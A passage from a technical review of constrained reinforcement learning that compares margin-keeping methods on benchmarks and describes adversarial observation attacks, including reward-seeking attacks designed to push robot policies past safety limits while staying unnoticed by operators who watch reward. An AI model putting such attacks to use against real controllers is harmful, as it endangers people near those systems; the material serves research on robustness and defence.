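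Their August 2025 preprint states that the bonus is active only when the policy's direction reduces cost, which would resolve the conflict. The published paper drops this statement, and neither the formulas nor the detailed pseudocode in the preprint's appendix contains such a check. The preprint's gate is also worse, because it opens further as cost rises. With the default sharpness of 0.3 and a negligible offset, it is 5 percent open when cost is 10 units below the limit and 95 percent open when cost is 10 units above it.

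The theory doesn't establish that the bonus pushes the policy inward either. Proposition 1 compares the improvement in the objective with and without the bonus, but as printed, its two sides are equal by definition for any bonus, even one that rewards collisions. The proof in the appendix does compare two different policies, but it assumes that the bonus pushes the policy inward.

The barrier penalizes added cost and rewards reduced cost, so if two actions change cost by the same amount in opposite directions, the safer one still scores higher. But an action that adds cost can score higher than a neutral one. If the barrier's penalty is p per unit of cost, an action that adds 3 units loses 3p, and a bonus larger than 3p more than makes up for the loss. Yang and colleagues report that performance was robust to ω and that the bonus helped on the velocity tasks, but neither test separates safer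 actions from riskier ones. Replacing |A_C| with max(0, −A_C) would limit the bonus to actions that reduce cost.

The bonus also adds a scaling coefficient to tune. Yang and colleagues found that its best value varied between tasks and even between random seeds, and they tuned it separately for each setting.

### Reweighting reward and penalty on a walking robot

*Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need* (Srisuchinnawong and Manoonpong, 2025) adapts the weights on reward and penalty, and tests the method on a physical robot. The signal is a physical quantity, such as how far the robot's body tilts, so the method protects a margin measured as distance from a dangerous state, not as unused expected cost.

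For each penalty i, let q_i be its estimated size divided by its threshold. The estimate allows for three standard deviations of variation, so that it covers nearly all of the robot's random exploration. The weights are then

Δ = min(1, Σ q_i²)

weight on reward = 1 − Δ

weight on penalty i = Δ × q_i² / Σ q_j².

If the tilt threshold is 10 degrees and the estimated sideways tilt is 5 degrees, the reward has a weight of 0.75 and the penalty has a weight of 0.25. At 9 degrees the weights are 0.19 and 0.81, and at 10 degrees the reward's weight is 0. If the robot tilts 8 degrees sideways and 4 degrees forwards, the sideways penalty has a weight of 0.64, the forward penalty 0.16 and the reward 0.2.

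With one penalty, the penalty's weight relative to reward is q²/(1 − q²), where q is the penalized quantity as a fraction of its threshold. This weight is 0.33 at half the threshold and 4.3 at nine tenths of it. Like the log barrier's, it grows without bound as q approaches 1, so it can match any Lagrange multiplier the constraint requires. The algorithm uses recent episodes to recompute the weights for every moment of the walking cycle, so it can be strict at the point in a step where the robot tends to tip and lenient elsewhere.

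In simulation, a 60-kilogram four-legged robot trained this way exceeded the tilt threshold once in 50,000 time steps. Its final speed was 0.6 metres per second, compared with about 0.3 under either a carefully tuned fixed penalty or CRPO, a method that ignores reward whenever a penalty exceeds a tolerance. The paper reports this as a 50 percent gain, but 0.6 is about double 0.3. With an ordinary multiplier, the robot tilted by about 20 degrees.

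Srisuchinnawong and Manoonpong then trained the real robot from scratch in five trials, each with 300 episodes and lasting almost an hour. The robot never fell, and its tilt stayed below 10 degrees. After about 10 minutes it walked at 0.1 metres per second with a tilt under 3 degrees, and after about 40 minutes it walked at 0.3 metres per second. Around episode 220 of one trial, it began to rock. The reward weight decreased and the penalty weights increased. Over the next five episodes, the robot changed its gait and slowed slightly, and the rocking then subsided.

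Five trials on a real robot without a fall are unusually good evidence for this field, where most results come only from simulation. But they are compatible with a chance of falling as high as 45 percent per trial, at 95 percent confidence. The researchers did not test any competing method on the real robot. The controller also favoured stability, because it produced smooth rhythmic movements and the researchers had fixed the joints that swing the legs sideways.

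The method also assumes that the best behaviour needs almost no penalty, and that neither the robot nor the learning process is highly sensitive to small changes. A simulated one-legged hopper breaks these assumptions. It travelled 20 percent further and used 57 percent less torque than with the default reward, but the method could not guarantee that it stayed upright.

### Shrinking the action

*Constraint-Aware Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Action Scaling* (Dawood, Siddiquie and colleagues, 2025) leaves the reward unchanged and modifies the agent's actions. One network learns to earn reward and proposes an action. A second network, the regulator, multiplies each component of that action by a factor ρ between 0 and 1 before the robot carries it out. At every step, the regulator responds to the predicted future cost of the proposed action, using the higher of two critics' estimates.

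The regulator minimises

w_c × Q_c(s, ρa) − w_s × log ρ,

where Q_c is the predicted cost and the two weights are fixed. Without the logarithm, the regulator could minimise cost by setting ρ to zero, and the robot would stop acting. A simple case shows how the terms balance. If predicted cost is proportional to ρ and equals q at full strength, the best factor is w_s/(w_c q), or 1 if that is smaller. With the settings that worked best on the Ant robot, w_c = 10 and w_s = 0.0015, a predicted cost of only 0.001 would cut the action to 15 percent of its strength. On the velocity tasks the cut need not be so severe, because the cost disappears once the robot slows to below its cap.

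Dawood and colleagues set the cost limit to zero, which leaves no room for a margin of unused expected cost, and aim for as few violations as possible. In simulation, one version of their method accumulated 1/126 as much cost during training as PPO with a PID multiplier on the Walker2d velocity task. A regulator with a single factor for the whole action did about as well on most robots but failed to learn on the humanoid, whose joints carry different risks. Adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the observations and actions reduced the return after a million steps from 2,571 to 1,510 and raised the cumulative cost from 412 to 849.

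The design suits problems where weaker actions are safer, as they usually are under a speed cap. It suits emergency braking less well, because a car that needs 25 metres to stop at full braking needs 50 metres at half. A well-trained regulator should leave the braking action unchanged, but it can't brake harder than the first network proposes. For future work, Dawood and colleagues list handling costs that don't depend on the size of the action and tuning the two weights automatically.

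### When the adjustment itself causes trouble

An adaptive weight that accumulates past violations can bring back the slow swings that a fixed curve avoids, and noise in the cost estimate keeps restarting swings that would otherwise die out. Noise also affects mechanisms without memory. The gate from the earlier example is at least half open when the measured cost is within 5 units of the limit. With the usual standard error of 9 for a twenty-episode batch, the measured cost falls in that range in 42 percent of batches for a policy exactly on the limit and in 24 percent for a policy 10 units inside it. The algorithm therefore often applies the exploration bonus at the wrong time. Averaging over more batches would reduce the noise but delay the response.

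A more obvious failure is excessive caution. If an incentive reaches too far inside the limit, the agent can satisfy it best by giving up the task. The toy problem with a CELU scale of 10 shows how quickly this happens as the penalty factor rises:

| η | Expected cost | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 19.9 | 63.8 |
| 20 | 7.3 | 27 |
| 40 | 1.7 | 6.5 |
| 49 or more | 0 | 0 |

This is especially dangerous if the penalty factor η can only rise. An untrained agent violates the limit because it hasn't learned to avoid hazards yet, and a one-way rule never reverses the increases that those violations cause. Suppose η starts at 4 and rises by 0.05 for each unit of excess cost. Twelve early batches with an average excess of 60 raise it to 40, and the agent ends with about a tenth of the reward it would have earned at η = 4. Noise also raises η. A policy with a true margin of 9 still appears to violate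 the limit in 16 percent of batches, so η keeps rising although the policy is safe.

Srisuchinnawong and Manoonpong's weights can fall again, but they can still get stuck if a threshold is unrealistic. If walking requires more torque than the threshold allows, the weight on reward is zero whenever the robot walks, so training doesn't reinforce walking. Halving the hopper's thresholds delayed progress, but the hopper still learned to move forward.

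An incentive that fades too early has the opposite effect. Some barrier methods reduce the barrier's weight during training to recover reward. In the toy problem, lowering the weight of a log barrier from 10 to 1 shrinks the margin from 4.3 to 0.5. Yang and colleagues saw the same tendency when they compared settings of τ. A larger τ, which weakens the barrier away from the limit, raised both reward and cost.

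P2BPO's two-way update avoids permanent severity but gives up the margin. A designer can avoid both problems by letting χ rise and fall but aiming the update at a tightened limit. In the toy problem, if the target and the centre of the softplus curve were both 20, χ would settle at 4.8 and hold the cost at 20. The update would find the χ needed to meet the target, but the designer would still have to choose the margin.

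## What benchmarks show when nobody attacks

In ordinary training, with no adversary, IP3O and related methods mostly met their cost limits and often earned more reward than the methods they were compared with. It is much less clear that the margin incentive caused these results.

### IP3O's experiments

Hazra and colleagues used a cost limit of 25 throughout, but a different CELU scale, a, for each family:

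| Family | Agents and tasks | a | IP3O's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Velocity | Ant, HalfCheetah, Humanoid, Swimmer | 0.5 | met the limit, with better returns than other compliant methods |
| Navigation | Point and Car, on Goal and Button | 0.1 | often exceeded the limit, with much higher reward, especially on Goal |
| Bullet Safety Gym | Ball and Car, on four tasks | 1.0 | best compliance, apart from the CarReach task, with slightly lower reward |

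Hazra and colleagues compared IP3O with unconstrained PPO, PPO with an ordinary multiplier, PPO with a PID multiplier, Constrained Policy Optimization, IPO and P3O. They also tested CUP, FOCOPS and a projection method from 2020, which first improve the policy and then move it back towards the permitted set. FOCOPS and the projection method earned more reward than IP3O on Ant and HalfCheetah but broke the limit. IPO and P3O earned less, which Hazra and colleagues attribute to the sharp change in their gradients near the boundary. IP3O's total violations within each task family were the lowest for the velocity and Bullet tasks and slightly above the lowest for navigation.

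The paper presents these results as training curves, with no table of final values, and its text does not state the number of random seeds. Readers can see which method performed best, but they can't calculate by how much or tell whether another set of runs would produce the same ranking.

The batches were also small. Training ran for 500 rounds of 5,000 steps, so each navigation batch held five episodes. If episode costs have a standard deviation of 40, as in the earlier example, the average of five has a standard error of about 18. A policy with a true expected cost of 15 would then appear to exceed the limit in 29 percent of batches. Such noise could explain some of IP3O's frequent violations in navigation and some of the apparent compliance elsewhere.

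The first ablation varied the parameter a on HalfCheetah and Humanoid. At 0.1, the agents earned more reward but often violated the cost limit. At 0.5, they complied and still earned a reasonable reward. Values above 0.5 barely improved compliance further. Hazra and colleagues suggest that this is because reward and cost both depend on speed in these tasks. A simpler possible explanation is that compliance can't improve once the cost is under the limit. Larger values of a may have kept widening the margin, which a measure of violations would miss.

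In a second ablation, Hazra and colleagues varied the limit on the level 1 Goal tasks and report that IP3O learned compliant policies for a range of limits. This is a little hard to reconcile with the frequent violations in their main navigation results, which included Goal tasks.

Hazra and colleagues also tested a multi-agent version in MetaDrive, with ten cars at an intersection and ten in a parking lot. After 2,000 training episodes, its collective reward was comparable to that of multi-agent versions of PPO and P3O. Reward was the primary objective in this test, and a car that crashes already loses its future reward. The test shows that the incentive did not make the driving worse, but it provides almost no evidence about margins because it compared reward, not cost.

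### The small margins of Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization

Yang and colleagues published numerical results, so their method is easier to judge. They trained four robots on velocity tasks with six seeds and set each cost limit at half the cost of an unconstrained TRPO agent. These limits are loose. The HalfCheetah limit of 450, for example, lets the robot go too fast on 45 percent of steps. The table gives the cost at the end of training with its 95 percent confidence interval, and the return in brackets.

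| Method | Hopper, limit 250 | Walker2d, limit 333 | Ant, limit 465 | HalfCheetah, limit 450 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization | 239 ± 3 (1,342) | 313 ± 18 (3,572) | 449 ± 8 (3,752) | 432 ± 16 (3,747) |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 259 ± 40 (1,307) | 295 ± 61 (2,785) | 467 ± 110 (3,444) | 515 ± 294 (3,303) |
| IPO | 247 ± 10 (1,096) | 344 ± 8 (3,138) | 505 ± 25 (3,966) | 476 ± 29 (3,835) |
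| APPO | 249 ± 4 (1,150) | 336 ± 8 (2,798) | 460 ± 4 (3,469) | 449 ± 4 (3,373) |
| EPO | 218 ± 62 (1,119) | 318 ± 12 (2,672) | 442 ± 20 (2,975) | 429 ± 18 (2,680) |

TRPO-Lagrangian is TRPO with an ordinary multiplier. APPO is PPO with an augmented Lagrangian, and EPO is the exterior-penalty method of Gao and colleagues.

Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization finished under the limit on all four tasks, by 3 to 6 percent. Its average return was higher than TRPO-Lagrangian's on every task, but the intervals are wide, and only the difference on Walker2d is statistically clear. None of the differences in average cost is statistically clear. The methods differed more noticeably in how much cost varied between runs. On HalfCheetah, TRPO-Lagrangian's interval of ±294 from six runs implies a standard deviation of roughly 370, so some runs must have ended far over the limit and others far under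 it. The corresponding figure for Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization is about 20.

Even a standard deviation of 20 is slightly more than the margin of 18. If run costs follow a bell curve, about one run in five would still finish above the limit on both HalfCheetah and Walker2d. On Hopper the margin is about two and a half standard deviations, which is much safer.

The other methods' results make it hard to credit the barrier with either the margin or the consistency. EPO penalises only violations, but it also finished under every limit, and by more than Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization on every task except Walker2d. APPO has no incentive to stay inside the limit, but its intervals were narrower on three of the four tasks. Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization does have a real advantage in reward. EPO and APPO both earned considerably less, APPO by 8 to 22 percent.

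IPO, by contrast, penalises cost below the limit but still exceeded the limit on three of the four tasks, so an interior penalty does not ensure compliance by itself. An unbounded log barrier should prevent such violations, so the likely cause is an implementation detail, such as a penalty capped below the shadow price or updates large enough to carry the policy past the barrier.

The appendix to the August 2025 preprint by Yang and colleagues has further results, the best of them on two Circle tasks with a cost limit of 100. Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization finished both with costs of about 89, roughly 11 percent below the limit. It also had the highest returns of the five methods tested, so the margin came with no visible loss of reward. TRPO-Lagrangian exceeded the limit on both tasks, with costs of 102 and 108.

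The appendix also tests trained velocity agents for ten episodes on new random seeds, and here the margin nearly disappears:

| Task | Limit | Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization | TRPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 250 | 252.5 | 234.3 |
| Walker2d | 333 | 331.7 | 272.7 |
| Ant | 465 | 465.9 | 466.2 |
| HalfCheetah | 450 | 443.4 | 221.9 |

On unseen seeds, TRPO-Lagrangian had the lower cost on three of the four tasks. This contradicts the claim, repeated in the published paper, that the new method performed better "while maintaining lower costs". The new method did have higher returns on Hopper, Ant and HalfCheetah. Its printed return on Walker2d is 34,011, almost certainly a misprint for 3,401, which would be slightly below TRPO-Lagrangian's 3,446. The test is probably too small to mean much. TRPO-Lagrangian's average cost on HalfCheetah fell from 515 to 222, which new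 seeds alone can hardly explain, so the test may have used a single trained agent per method.

Yang and colleagues also tested two other curves in place of their barrier and found the barrier the most stable of the three. As printed, one alternative is τx², which penalises a margin of 10 as much as a violation of 10 and so pushes the agent towards the limit from both sides. The other is an exponential, which, like the barrier, has a slope inside the limit. They did not test a curve that penalises only violations, which would have isolated the value of acting before a violation.

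### P2BPO and an independent rerun

Dey and colleagues tested P2BPO on eight tasks with a cost limit of 25 and three seeds, then ran the trained policies for 128 episodes. On six tasks, its average cost was between 22 and 27. It had large margins on the other two, Ant and Humanoid, but so did almost all the other methods. On Humanoid, all nine methods had a cost of zero, while their returns ranged from 487 to 4,632. Methods can therefore differ greatly in reward for reasons unrelated to how close their costs are to the limit.

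P2BPO earned the highest return of the methods that met the limit on seven of the eight tasks. On the eighth, the level 1 Goal task with the Point robot, its cost was 27. Some of its winning returns were low, such as −0.2 on the Button task with the Car robot. P3O, which uses a boundary-only penalty, had lower costs and lower returns than P2BPO on five of the six tasks where P2BPO ended near the limit. P2BPO's small margins are consistent with its update rule, which steers towards the limit. IPO exceeded the limit on seven of the eight tasks, by as much as 118 units.

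In *Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization*, Milosevic, Müller and Scherf (2025) independently reran P2BPO, P3O and several other methods on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks, using five seeds, 10 million steps and a cost limit of 25. P2BPO exceeded the limit on five tasks. Its cost was 125 on the Car robot's Button task, where Dey and colleagues had reported 24, and 40 on the Point robot's Goal task, where they had reported 27. Its returns on both tasks were also much higher, as would be expected if the penalty were too weak.

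Milosevic and colleagues suspect a missing penalty coefficient. P2BPO's printed loss omits χ, so a rerun that follows it would test a weaker algorithm. I don't think this refutes P2BPO's results, but the published description isn't enough to reproduce them.

The paper's own method, C3PO, uses a moving limit. With a log barrier, each barrier weight has its own best policy. As the weight shrinks, these policies move from deep inside the permitted region to its edge, along a route called the central path. In the toy problem, the best policy has a cost of 0 at a weight of 100, 20.7 at a weight of 10 and 24.5 at a weight of 1. C3PO imitates this path without a barrier. On each update, it penalises any predicted rise in cost beyond 5 percent of the remaining margin. An agent with a cost of zero and a limit of 25 can therefore raise its cost by 1.25 on the first update without penalty, then by 1.19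 on the second. With an allowance of 100 percent, the algorithm would be P3O.

In theory, C3PO ends at the limit, but in the experiments it exceeded the limit on two of the eight tasks and finished 5 to 24 units below it on the other six. P3O also exceeded the limit on two tasks. PPO exceeded it on four tasks with an ordinary multiplier and on three with a PID multiplier, although several of these excesses were under 2 units.

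The rerun did not include IP3O or Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization. More recent work shows that agents can meet the cost limit without a margin incentive. Yu and colleagues changed only how the multiplier responds to cost, and their agents met the limit in all six settings on HASARD, a benchmark of first-person tasks built on the video game Doom. In several settings, the agents also had higher reward and lower cost than the human baseline.

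### What a margin costs in reward

The rerun by Milosevic and colleagues happens to contain a rough measurement of the price of a margin, because the methods ended at different costs. These are the results for Ant:

| Method | Cost | Return |
|---|---|---|
| P2BPO | 32.3 | 3,269 |
| PPO with ordinary multiplier | 28.9 | 3,210 |
| PPO with PID multiplier | 26.2 | 3,205 |
| Constrained Policy Optimization | 25.1 | 3,106 |
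| P3O | 21.2 | 3,122 |
| C3PO | 15.0 | 3,043 |
| C-TRPO | 13.2 | 3,019 |

C-TRPO, C3PO's predecessor, builds a barrier into the trust region. Ranking the seven points by return gives the same order as ranking them by cost, except for one swap in the middle. A straight line through the points has a slope of about 12.5, so a margin of 5 would reduce return by about 63 units, or 2 percent. That seems a small loss, but it is large per unit of cost compared with unconstrained PPO, which earned 5,402 at a cost of 887, or less than 3 extra units of return for each unit of cost beyond the limit. Return is more sensitive to cost when the limit is tight, as in the toy problem.

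The pattern is the same on HalfCheetah, where C-TRPO's cost is 14 units lower than the PID multiplier's and its return is 6 percent lower. These comparisons are between different algorithms, so factors other than the margin may explain part of each difference. They also cover only tasks where speed produces both reward and cost.

The relation does not hold on other tasks. In a Circle task with a racing car, C3PO had a higher return than the PID multiplier (25.9 versus 8.1) and a lower cost (5.0 versus 33.3).

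### How a method can gain reward and margin together

In the toy problem, the most reward available, R(c), falls from 75 to 64 when the agent lowers its cost from 25 to 20. Yet Yang and colleagues report more reward and more margin than TRPO-Lagrangian on three of four velocity tasks. Both can improve together because real training usually earns less than the most reward available at each cost. For example, if one algorithm earns only 60 at a cost of 25, another can earn 62 at a cost of 20.

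An agent can earn less reward than its cost limit allows if its cost fluctuates. Suppose the limit is 25 and an agent's cost alternates between 15 and 35. Its cost averages 25, but its reward averages 71, which is less than it would earn at a steady 25, because the reward gained at 35 does not make up for the reward lost at 15. A steady agent earns 71 at a cost of 23.1. Removing swings of 10 units therefore lets the agent keep a margin of about 2, or 8 percent of the limit, without losing reward. That is similar in size to the margins that Yang and colleagues measured.

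The same arithmetic applies to separate training runs that end at different costs. If half of the runs finish far below the limit and half far above it, their average return is lower than if they had all finished at the average cost. Some of the reward advantage over TRPO-Lagrangian may come from this averaging, especially on HalfCheetah.

Milosevic and colleagues offer a different explanation. With neural networks, the boundary is curved and the reward has local optima along it. An agent that reaches the boundary early may get stuck at a poor spot, while an agent that approaches slowly through the interior has more freedom to find a good spot. They illustrate this with a sketch and training curves they describe as hand-picked.

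The racing-car task provides mixed support. C3PO beat both Lagrangian versions on cost and easily beat the PID version on return. But Constrained Policy Optimization, which doesn't follow a central path, earned a return of 29.8, more than C3PO, with a cost of 23.1, close to the limit. P3O finished well inside the limit, at 13.1, but earned only 0.9. Staying well inside the limit is evidently neither necessary nor sufficient for good learning.

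### Whether the baselines had a fair chance

Dey and colleagues had the strictest tuning rule, keeping each algorithm's settings the same across all eight tasks. Hazra and colleagues chose a different value of a for each benchmark family, and their ablation shows how much that choice matters. They took the baseline implementations from OmniSafe and do not describe tuning them in a similar way. A PID multiplier has three gains that would also deserve tuning, and a user could adjust the safety of any baseline by changing the limit.

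Yang and colleagues tuned the exploration bonus for each setting. For TRPO-Lagrangian, the preprint lists a multiplier that starts at 0, has a step size of 0.01 and cannot exceed 2. If the update uses raw episode costs, a cost 100 above the limit raises the multiplier by 1, so two such batches take it from 0 to its cap. An excess of that size is ordinary when limits are in the hundreds. The baseline may have swung between no penalty on cost and the maximum penalty, which would explain the very wide spread on HalfCheetah. The cap could also be too low to keep cost within the limit at all, depending on how the code scales its advantages. The published comparison does not include a PID multiplier, the standard remedy for these swings.

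The papers also measure uncertainty differently. Dey and colleagues' intervals describe variation across 128 test episodes. Because the intervals come from only three trained policies, they are of little use for predicting the results of a fourth training run.

Most of the numbers describe final policies. Milosevic and colleagues distinguish two goals that papers often mix. Safe exploration requires the agent to respect the limit throughout training, while safe convergence requires this only of the finished policy. They evaluate safe convergence, as do the tables of Dey and colleagues and Yang and colleagues. Violations during training appear only in the curves. This is a strange omission for Yang and colleagues, whose theory predicts less cumulative violation than any Lagrangian method. They could have tested that prediction directly by adding up the excess cost over training. Hazra and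 colleagues summarise violations in a chart, but they don't define the measure in the text or say which part of training it covers.

### The missing run with a tightened limit

None of these four papers reports a Lagrangian baseline trained with a stricter limit than the one used for scoring. Without that baseline, nobody can separate the effect of a penalty curve from the effect of training toward a lower limit. If IP3O finishes at 20 under a limit of 25, the obvious comparison is a PID multiplier trained with a limit of 20.

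The experiment would have been easy to add, because three groups already trained their new methods under several limits. Hazra and colleagues did so with IP3O, Dey and colleagues trained P2BPO with limits of 25, 50 and 100, and Yang and colleagues trained their method with limits at 25, 50 and 75 percent of the unconstrained cost. Each group varied the limit only for its new method.

APPO would be a good control because it finished within about 1 percent of every limit in Yang and colleagues' table. Lowering its limits by 4 percent would probably have given it margins similar to those of Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization. APPO would still have had a lower return, since it already earned less at the looser limits. Explaining that difference would require changing one part at a time, starting with TRPO-Lagrangian's multiplier settings and the exploration bonus.

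The informative test of IP3O would be to tighten the PID baseline's limit until both methods finish at the same average cost, then compare their returns, their spread between runs and their total excess over the real limit during training. On Ant, the slope measured above suggests that tightening the limit from 25 to 20 would reduce the baseline's return by only about 2 percent. If IP3O did no better than that baseline, its curve would just be another way to choose a stricter target. In the toy problem, a tighter limit barely lowered the first overshoot, so any advantage of IP3O would probably appear early in training, which the published tables leave out.

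## What attacks do to policies trained under a cost limit

The benchmark results so far come from simulations with accurate sensors and no adversary. An adversary tries to make the agent break its cost limit. It can alter the agent's observations, for example by making a car's speed read lower than it is; the agent's actions, for example by weakening a braking command; or the environment's dynamics, for example by spilling oil on the road. *Robust Gymnasium* (2025), a benchmark for such disruptions, also includes corrupted rewards, which affect an agent only while it is learning. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (2024), a survey, divides attacks into only two kinds, those on observations and those on dynamics.

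The attacks described below all alter the agent's observations. When the agent is in state s, the attacker shows it a slightly different state s̃, and the agent chooses its action based on s̃. The environment applies that action to the real state s, so reward and cost depend on s and the action. To keep the attack small, researchers usually let each number in the observation change by at most ε, a fixed perturbation size.

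### Why an attack does more than noise

Random noise can have much less effect than an attack of the same size. Suppose an agent's acceleration depends equally on 30 sensor readings, and an error in one reading changes it by at most one unit. An attacker pushes all 30 errors in the direction that raises acceleration, for a total of 30 units. Independent random errors mostly cancel, so their typical total is √(30/3), or about 3.2 units. The attack is therefore roughly nine times as strong as typical noise. It can also push the same way at every step, while noise keeps changing direction.

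Testing a policy on new random seeds is milder still. New seeds change the starting position or the layout, but these still come from the training distribution. An average over many seeds therefore does not measure what happens when an attacker chooses the agent's inputs.

### Seeking cost and seeking reward

Liu and colleagues, who introduced the idea of tempting policies, built two attackers for agents with a cost limit. Both use critics, the networks that predict how much cost or reward will follow an action:

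cost-seeking attack: choose s̃ to maximise Q_C(s, π(s̃))

reward-seeking attack: choose s̃ to maximise Q_R(s, π(s̃)).

The policy receives the false state s̃, but the critic evaluates the resulting action in the real state s. The attacker starts from the true observation and follows the critic's gradient back through the policy to find the small change to the observation that most raises the critic's prediction. It repeats this for up to 200 small steps, keeping the result within ε of the true observation. The search takes less than 10 milliseconds, but it requires a copy of the policy and both critics.

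The reward-seeking attack tries to raise reward, as ordinary training does, but any attack that raises the reward of a best permitted policy must turn it into a tempting policy, which breaks the limit. In the toy problem, an attack that raises the best permitted policy's reward from 75 to 80 must raise its cost from 25 to at least 27.6. The argument does not cover policies that earn less reward than the limit allows. For example, an attack could raise the reward of a policy with a cost of 20 from 64 to 75 without breaking the limit.

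Liu and colleagues call an attack stealthy if it does not lower the agent's reward. They argue that operators can easily monitor speed or progress towards a goal, while a safety problem may stay hidden until a collision. A sudden rise in reward might look suspicious, but they reply that people usually set alarms for poor performance, because it is hard to say what counts as too good. This reply is plausible for a delivery that arrives early, but less convincing when the cost is for speeding, because a second speedometer that the attacker can't reach would reveal the violation.

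### Results on six robot tasks

Liu and colleagues trained PPO with a PID multiplier on six tasks from Bullet Safety Gym, pairing each of three robots (Car, Drone and Ant) with Run and Circle. In Run, the robot earns reward for moving fast between two boundaries and incurs cost for crossing a boundary or exceeding a speed cap. The appendix gives a cost limit of 5 for all six tasks and episode lengths of 100 to 300 steps. The perturbation size was 0.05 for Car and 0.025 for Drone and Ant. They used five training seeds per task and tested each trained policy for 50 episodes.

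The table gives the average cost, with the reward in brackets. "Action-change attack" is an existing attack, designed for ordinary reinforcement learning, that searches for the observation that changes the policy's choice of action the most.

| Task | No attack | Random noise | Action-change attack | Cost-seeking attack | Reward-seeking attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Run | 0.2 (561) | 16.7 (553) | 0.0 (501) | 184.0 (625) | 184.1 (625) |
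| Drone-Run | 0.0 (346) | 20.5 (347) | 48.3 (351) | 79.0 (340) | 78.8 (359) |
| Ant-Run | 1.3 (703) | 2.2 (700) | 7.1 (692) | 65.6 (693) | 120.7 (714) |
| Car-Circle | 1.3 (447) | 29.6 (404) | 4.9 (181) | 38.6 (248) | 89.2 (296) |
| Drone-Circle | 4.6 (707) | 14.3 (659) | 42.0 (265) | 24.1 (153) | 20.0 (122) |
| Ant-Circle | 4.5 (187) | 4.9 (184) | 4.9 (178) | 67.4 (186) | 80.6 (232) |

In Car-Run, the unattacked policy had a cost of 0.16, about 3 percent of the limit. Each of the new attacks raised the cost to 184 in a 200-step episode and the reward from 561 to 625. The cost under attack had a standard deviation of less than 1, which suggests that the car passed its speed cap soon after the start and stayed above it. Reward in this task is mostly distance covered, so the attacked car was probably only about 11 percent faster, but every step over the cap adds the same cost, however far over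 the car is.

The reward-seeking attack was stealthy in four of the six tasks. In the other two, any operator would notice the drop in reward, which was a third in Car-Circle and more than 80 percent in Drone-Circle.

The reward-seeking attack often raised cost more than the cost-seeking one. Liu and colleagues prove that no attack can raise cost more than an exact cost-seeking attack, so the version they could compute must fall well short of the exact one. One likely reason is that the critic predicts what will happen if the attack stops after the current action, but the attack continues. Another is that a safe policy rarely incurs cost, so the cost critic has few examples of cost to learn from. Liu and colleagues also suggest that the attacks depend on how accurate the critics are.

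Random noise alone pushed cost over the limit in four tasks, so these policies were fragile even without an adversary. In Car-Run, though, noise caused less than a tenth of the cost that the attacks did. The action-change attack lowered Car-Run's reward to 501 and its cost to 0.04, because a slower car also exceeds the speed limit less. The same attack pushed cost over the limit in three other tasks, so attacks designed for ordinary reinforcement learning can cause violations here, but not reliably. An attack that directly minimised reward kept the cost below 1.2 in all four tasks for which Liu and colleagues report it.

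Policies trained with algorithms other than PPO were also vulnerable. In Car-Run, the two attacks raised the cost of FOCOPS policies from zero to between 25 and 27. They raised the cost of CVPO, which learns from stored experience, from almost zero to 23 under one attack and 14 under the other. With SAC and a Lagrange multiplier, the result depended heavily on how much randomness training encouraged. The cost-seeking attack produced a cost of 168 at the highest setting and 42 at the lowest. These studies did not test attacks on IP3O or Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization.

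### Training under attack

Liu and colleagues propose adversarial training as a defence. The attacker corrupts the agent's observations while the agent collects experience, and the usual algorithm then maximises reward subject to the cost limit, with both reward and cost measured under attack. The perturbation grows from zero to full size during training, because a strong attack at the start could stop the agent from exploring.

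In theory, a policy that meets the cost limit under the exact cost-seeking attack meets it under every attack of the same size. The table shows how far this holds for the attacks that could be computed. Rewards are measured without an attack, and the brackets show the change from ordinary training. Each pair of costs lists the cost under the cost-seeking attack first and the reward-seeking attack second.

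| Task | Reward, trained on cost-seeking attack | Costs | Reward, trained on reward-seeking attack | Costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Run | 506 (−10%) | 0.0, 0.0 | 498 (−11%) | 0.0, 0.0 |
| Drone-Run | 263 (−24%) | 3.0, 13.5 | 226 (−35%) | 3.6, 6.6 |
| Ant-Run | 615 (−12%) | 2.2, 5.3 | 596 (−15%) | 1.0, 1.6 |
| Car-Circle | 270 (−40%) | 1.4, 9.0 | 275 (−39%) | 2.2, 1.7 |
| Drone-Circle | 310 (−56%) | 0.9, 11.2 | 358 (−49%) | 6.8, 2.4 |
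| Ant-Circle | 122 (−35%) | 1.9, 9.0 | 123 (−34%) | 5.7, 3.0 |

Despite these large improvements, policies trained against the cost-seeking attack still exceeded the cost limit of 5 under the reward-seeking attack in five of the six tasks. Policies trained against the reward-seeking attack exceeded it under at least one of the two attacks in three tasks. In Drone-Circle, both kinds of policy also exceeded the limit under the older action-change attack, with costs of 7.6 and 12.3.

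This protection reduces the agent's reward even when nobody attacks it, by about a tenth in Car-Run and about half in Drone-Circle. An agent that can't trust its readings has to stay further from unsafe states, and it probably loses more reward by doing so on a task that requires precise flying than on one where the car can slow down.

Training with random noise protected mainly against random noise. In Car-Run, it lowered the cost under noise from 16.7 to 1.0 and kept almost all of the reward, but the cost under the cost-seeking attack stayed at 184.

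Liu and colleagues also tested a KL penalty, which trains the policy to choose nearly the same actions for a corrupted observation as for the true one. When the cost-seeking attack supplied the corrupted observations, the penalty lowered Car-Run's cost under that attack to 3.3 with little loss of reward. In Car-Circle the cost was still 91, and in Ant-Circle the agent learned almost nothing. They argue that both new attacks tend to find observations that lead the policy to choose higher-reward actions, so the penalty discourages those actions even in real states where they would be right.

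Adversarial training requires attacking the robot while it gathers experience, which may be expensive or dangerous outside a simulator. *Towards Robust and Safe Reinforcement Learning with Benign Off-policy Data* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) introduces SAFER, a method that learns robust behaviour from experience gathered without attacks.

### Attacking a policy from recordings alone

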